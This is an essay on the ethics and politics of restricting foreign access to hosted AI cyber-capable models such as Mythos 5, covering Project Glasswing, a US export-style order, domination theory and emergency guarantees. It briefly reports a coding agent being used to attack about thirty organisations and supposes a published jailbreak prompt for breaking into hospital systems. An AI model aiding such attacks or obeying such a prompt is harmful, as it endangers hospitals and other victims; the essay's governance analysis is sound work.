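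A government that licenses a chip sale has to predict what the buyer will do for years, because it can't easily get the chip back. The developer of a hosted model can watch what users do and close an account at the first sign of an attack. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Monitoring can fail. In 2025, a group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Even so, a government that withholds a monitored model from a whole country has to explain why watching users and cutting off the dangerous ones wouldn't be enough. It doesn't have to explain this for chips, because nobody can supervise their use as closely.

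Hosting also gives the controlling state more power over the users it accepts. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two ways a state at the centre of a network can exploit its position. It can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski see the June order as an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is just as important for governments. A foreign ministry that asks an American model to look for flaws in its software shows an American company where that software is weak. The ministry would reveal much less if it bought chips and ran its own model.

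The justification for restricting a hosted model has to be stronger in one respect, because the developer can supervise the model's use, and it must also cover a power that chip controls barely involve. It can be weaker in another respect, because an initial refusal that lasts a few weeks does little harm to a hosted customer, and the developer can reverse it in minutes once the danger has passed, whereas a data centre that doesn't receive its chips may lose its financing.

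### Who gets the strongest models abroad

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which it didn't name. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, lists 15 partner countries, all American allies except India and Switzerland. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

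Anthropic's criteria had more to do with the size of the danger than with alliances. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible standard if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few participants. But Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so its health service could never qualify by size, however badly an attack would hurt Estonians. Small countries therefore have to rely on the companies that supply their software.

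The European Union had to ask for access for months. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first partners, and no EU law requires companies to give public agencies access to their models, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, but the EU lost it days later when Lutnick's order arrived. The Financial Times had already listed ENISA as a partner, probably referring to the same offer. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after other selected partners received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). The EU also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it didn't depend on Anthropic alone.

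It is harder to establish who outside the United States can use the most dangerous functions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) identifies it as a version of Astra. It finds exploitable flaws and develops repairs, and security teams apply for it through a programme called Daybreak (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Sophos, a British security company, joined Daybreak in August, but that doesn't prove it has the specialised cyber models, because only one of Daybreak's two tiers includes them (Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). ENISA was testing Astra in September (BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), but that was two months before the cyber version came out.

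The presumption that an owner may refuse to sell applies better to Anthropic's choice of partners than to the blocked sale of servers to Brazil, but not perfectly, because Anthropic expands Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. An Indonesian bank that is refused access can't tell whether Anthropic turned it down for weak security or the US government objected to its country. If Anthropic alone decided, the bank can look for another supplier, but if the government had a veto, the government owes the bank the same kind of reasons it owes a Brazilian company refused chips.

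Reddie warns that companies are becoming the gatekeepers of strategic technology, although their commercial interests may not match the public's. They understand the models better than most officials do, and Anthropic's standard, which considers how many people an attack would hurt, is arguably fairer than anything in the June order. Still, a company can change its standard without consulting anyone. If companies published their criteria, gave reasons for each refusal and reported how many applicants from each country succeed, outsiders could more easily check their decisions, and attackers would learn little.

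### What defenders can claim

The best argument for selective access is that by giving Mythos 5 to a few hundred software makers, Anthropic can protect many people in countries that have no partners. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta and one in Ohio run the same email server. If the model helps the server's maker find a flaw, both hospitals can install the fix, even though neither has used the model.

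The argument doesn't cover software that only one country uses. For example, nobody in California is likely to check the program that runs Indonesia's land registry. Repairs can also endanger people who are slow to install them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so selective access could leave an understaffed hospital more exposed than before. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency after a 2022 attack on its government's computers, would have urgently needed this kind of help.

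A developer that builds a very effective tool for finding flaws contributes to the danger, so withholding the model from such defenders may be worse than failing to help them. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic could reply that these companies would have built their models anyway, which is probably true of most of them. But people who introduce a risk usually owe a warning to those who bear it. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify any country its nuclear accident may affect, without having to agree that anyone was owed a reactor.

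A duty to warn is still far from a duty to share the model. Each extra partner is another organisation whose password someone might steal. Suppose that in a given year the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 for each partner, and that the partners' risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then:

200 partners: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

2,000 partners: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. With 200,000 partners, one would expect about 200 thefts a year. Unlike an attacker who has copied the model's parameters, one who gets in can be stopped, but might do a lot of damage first. Each defender could have a sound claim, but giving them all direct access would be close to releasing the model to the public.

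Giving defenders the model's results instead of the model itself removes much of the conflict. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own software and suggest repairs, but they cannot give it other instructions. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The company has to check that customers own the software they submit, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a widely used program would be very useful to an attacker.

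Some defenders can't use such a service. A foreign army won't show its code to an American company, especially given reports, mentioned by Chatham House, that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. An organisation without engineers to install the repairs can't benefit from them either.

Defenders in other countries therefore have a good claim to prompt warnings and repairs, and to a scanning service at a price they can afford. Those who protect systems that nobody else will check, and who can keep the model safe, have a claim to use it directly. These claims are stronger than most claims to chips, because sending a repair to Jakarta takes nothing from Ohio and may protect Ohio too. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in December that Europe's cybersecurity is only as strong as its weakest link (Newsbomb's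 *Politico για Anthropic*). The same is true of any two countries whose banks and hospitals exchange data.

### May a government put its own people first?

American officials could accept all this and still want American hospitals to have the model first. Most people think a government may favour its own citizens to some extent. In "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains this by arguing that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that states divide these duties among themselves because that is an efficient way to carry them out. Swimmers on a crowded beach leave rescues to the lifeguard for the same reason. On this view, if some people have no state able to protect them, the duty to do so falls back on everyone else.

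Goodin's argument permits the US government to look after people in Ohio and leave people in Jakarta to the Indonesian government, provided the Indonesian government can look after them. The US government can't rely on that division of labour while withholding the AI model that Indonesia would need to do so.

Philosophers debated a similar question about vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Ezekiel Emanuel, Allen Buchanan and colleagues argued that a government may keep vaccines for its own residents until deaths fall to the level of a bad flu season, which societies accept without emergency measures, and must then share them. They also argued that a country may not keep more doses because its own scientists developed the vaccine.

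In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's approval, blocked a shipment of 250,000 Covid vaccine doses to Australia. Hundreds of Italians were dying of Covid every day, while Australia had hardly any cases, so Emanuel and colleagues could probably have accepted Italy's decision under their standard. They would have had to condemn it if the two countries' situations had been reversed.

An equivalent standard for a model like Mythos would let American defenders use it first until their risk of a serious attack returned to what it was before such models existed. That may take a while, but two differences from vaccines make the period of priority harder to justify. Unlike a vaccine dose, which can be used only once, a model can serve several countries at the same time if the developer has enough computing power. Also, a vaccinated Italian gains only a little when an Australian is vaccinated,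 while an insecure Australian supplier can give an attacker a way into American companies.

Real scarcity could justify giving some applicants priority. A developer may have too few staff to vet applicants or too few chips to serve them, so some have to wait. Emanuel's principle supports putting Americans near the front of the queue. It doesn't support leaving capacity unused, and it doesn't obviously support taking the model away from foreigners who already had it.

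Lutnick's June order also wrongly treated US residents differently according to nationality. Emanuel and colleagues wrote about residents, not citizens, so under their approach an Australian working in San Francisco would have been vaccinated along with her neighbours. The order barred her from a model her neighbours could still use, even though she pays American taxes and depends on the same hospitals. It could be defended only as a precaution against spies, and that would require some reason to suspect her besides her nationality.

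Some Americans would extend the priority to close allies. The congresswoman Lori Trahan thinks it was wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because Washington relies on them (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). This argument from reciprocity gives Australia a better claim than a country that shares no intelligence. But it can't settle whether an Australian retailer should come before a Kenyan water company, since the retailer hasn't shared any intelligence and the danger in Kenya is greater.

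### When access depends on permission

If Pettit is right that unchecked power makes people unfree, even a country that has every model it wants may have a complaint. His stock example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases, but who still has to keep the master in a good mood. A government whose banks and hospitals run on American models might similarly avoid annoying Washington, even if Washington never threatens it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions for continued access, such as limits on working with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such limits as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

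Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, imagines a gentle giant who lives near a village. He could enslave the villagers but only wants to be left alone. Kramer thinks their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere, so they are almost as free as if he weren't there. Applied to AI, this argument would once have reassured American allies. But Washington's June order cut them off at a few hours' notice, over a weakness that other models may have shared, and so made their dependence worse on Kramer's account as well as Pettit's. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned afterwards that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

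The problem is more serious for some countries than for others. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett holds that domination depends on how hard it is for the weaker party to leave, how much more power the stronger party has, and whether any effective rule limits that power. A Danish student who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to another chatbot, since even Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a business that had built Fable 5 into its daily operations had to stop in the middle of its work. The EU has some bargaining power because a Dutch company makes the machines needed to make advanced chips, whereas Malaysia has little. No rule protected any of them, because Lutnick had published no criteria and needed nobody's consent.

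The US government takes this kind of dependence seriously in its own case. On 5 June, a week before the order, a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, Chatham House reports. It also called for several suppliers and for control over the systems that run important missions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend almost the same policy to countries that depend on the United States. Since the US government won't let an American company restrict its use of a model, it has little reason to find it strange that France doesn't want an American official to restrict French use.

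A foreign veto is not always a wrong. All countries depend on others for something, and the United States itself relies on factories in Taiwan. Dependence becomes objectionable when one side can cut off something essential, the other has no good alternative, and no agreed rule applies. A remedy could change any one of these conditions.

### Guarantees and emergencies

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that a dependent state negotiate access at government level, as countries do for energy and defence supplies, and ask for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the producing country breaks the agreement. As insurance, they say, the state should also use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model on domestic computers. They estimate that enough hardware for government and essential services would cost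 tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

Each part of the guarantee would have made a difference in June. Published criteria would have let outsiders ask why Fable 5 failed a test that similar models passed. Consultation might have revealed that an allied body, Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release and was well placed to judge Amazon's report. The proposed exemption for allies is less fair, because it would protect a hospital in Oslo but not an equally careful one in Jakarta. An exemption for any defender that meets a security standard would serve the purpose better.

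Woodward and Rogoyski want states to have a fallback as well as a guarantee of access, because they think such promises are never fully credible. Their example is GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own satellites despite being a US ally for decades. A guarantee still has some use, because a government faces worse consequences for cutting off access if it has signed an agreement not to.

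The fallback has a weakness of its own. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips to run Kimi K3, its largest open-weight model. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that comes to:

64 × $40,000 = $2,560,000

Most governments can afford several such systems. But a Malaysian hospital group would still need an American licence for the chips, so protection against losing American models also depends on American permission, unless Washington makes it easy to buy small numbers of chips for such purposes. Refusing both the model and the hardware for a substitute needs a much stronger justification than refusing either one alone.

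The most serious objection to guarantees is that they would remove a power governments need. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets a popular model to help anyone break into hospitals' computer systems. The government couldn't spend a month consulting its allies. It might have to cut off every user within the hour, including careful defenders, because criminals could have stolen their accounts.

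A sensible guarantee would leave that power in place and limit how the government may use it afterwards. Similarly, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend many rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and they must tell the other members what they have suspended and why. An agreement on models could allow an immediate shutdown for up to fourteen days. To extend it, the government would have to show its evidence to a reviewer whom both sides trust. Unless foreign users posed a special danger, the shutdown would also apply to domestic users, so American companies and voters would have a reason to object to a careless one. Defenders in any country would get their access back first.

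This would have been a small burden on Washington in June, because the fourteen days would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax the order anyway. It would also answer much of Pettit's complaint, because a government that has to satisfy a reviewer no longer has unchecked power.

Some emergencies would be harder to handle, because the evidence might come from a spy inside the government that wants its access back, or the danger might last for years. The agreement would then have to let the controlling state exclude a particular country for longer and let the reviewer see the evidence in secret. A president could also ignore the agreement, as presidents have ignored others, and foreign hospitals would lose the model in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to regularly test the switch to a fallback is therefore worth following even for a country with an excellent guarantee.
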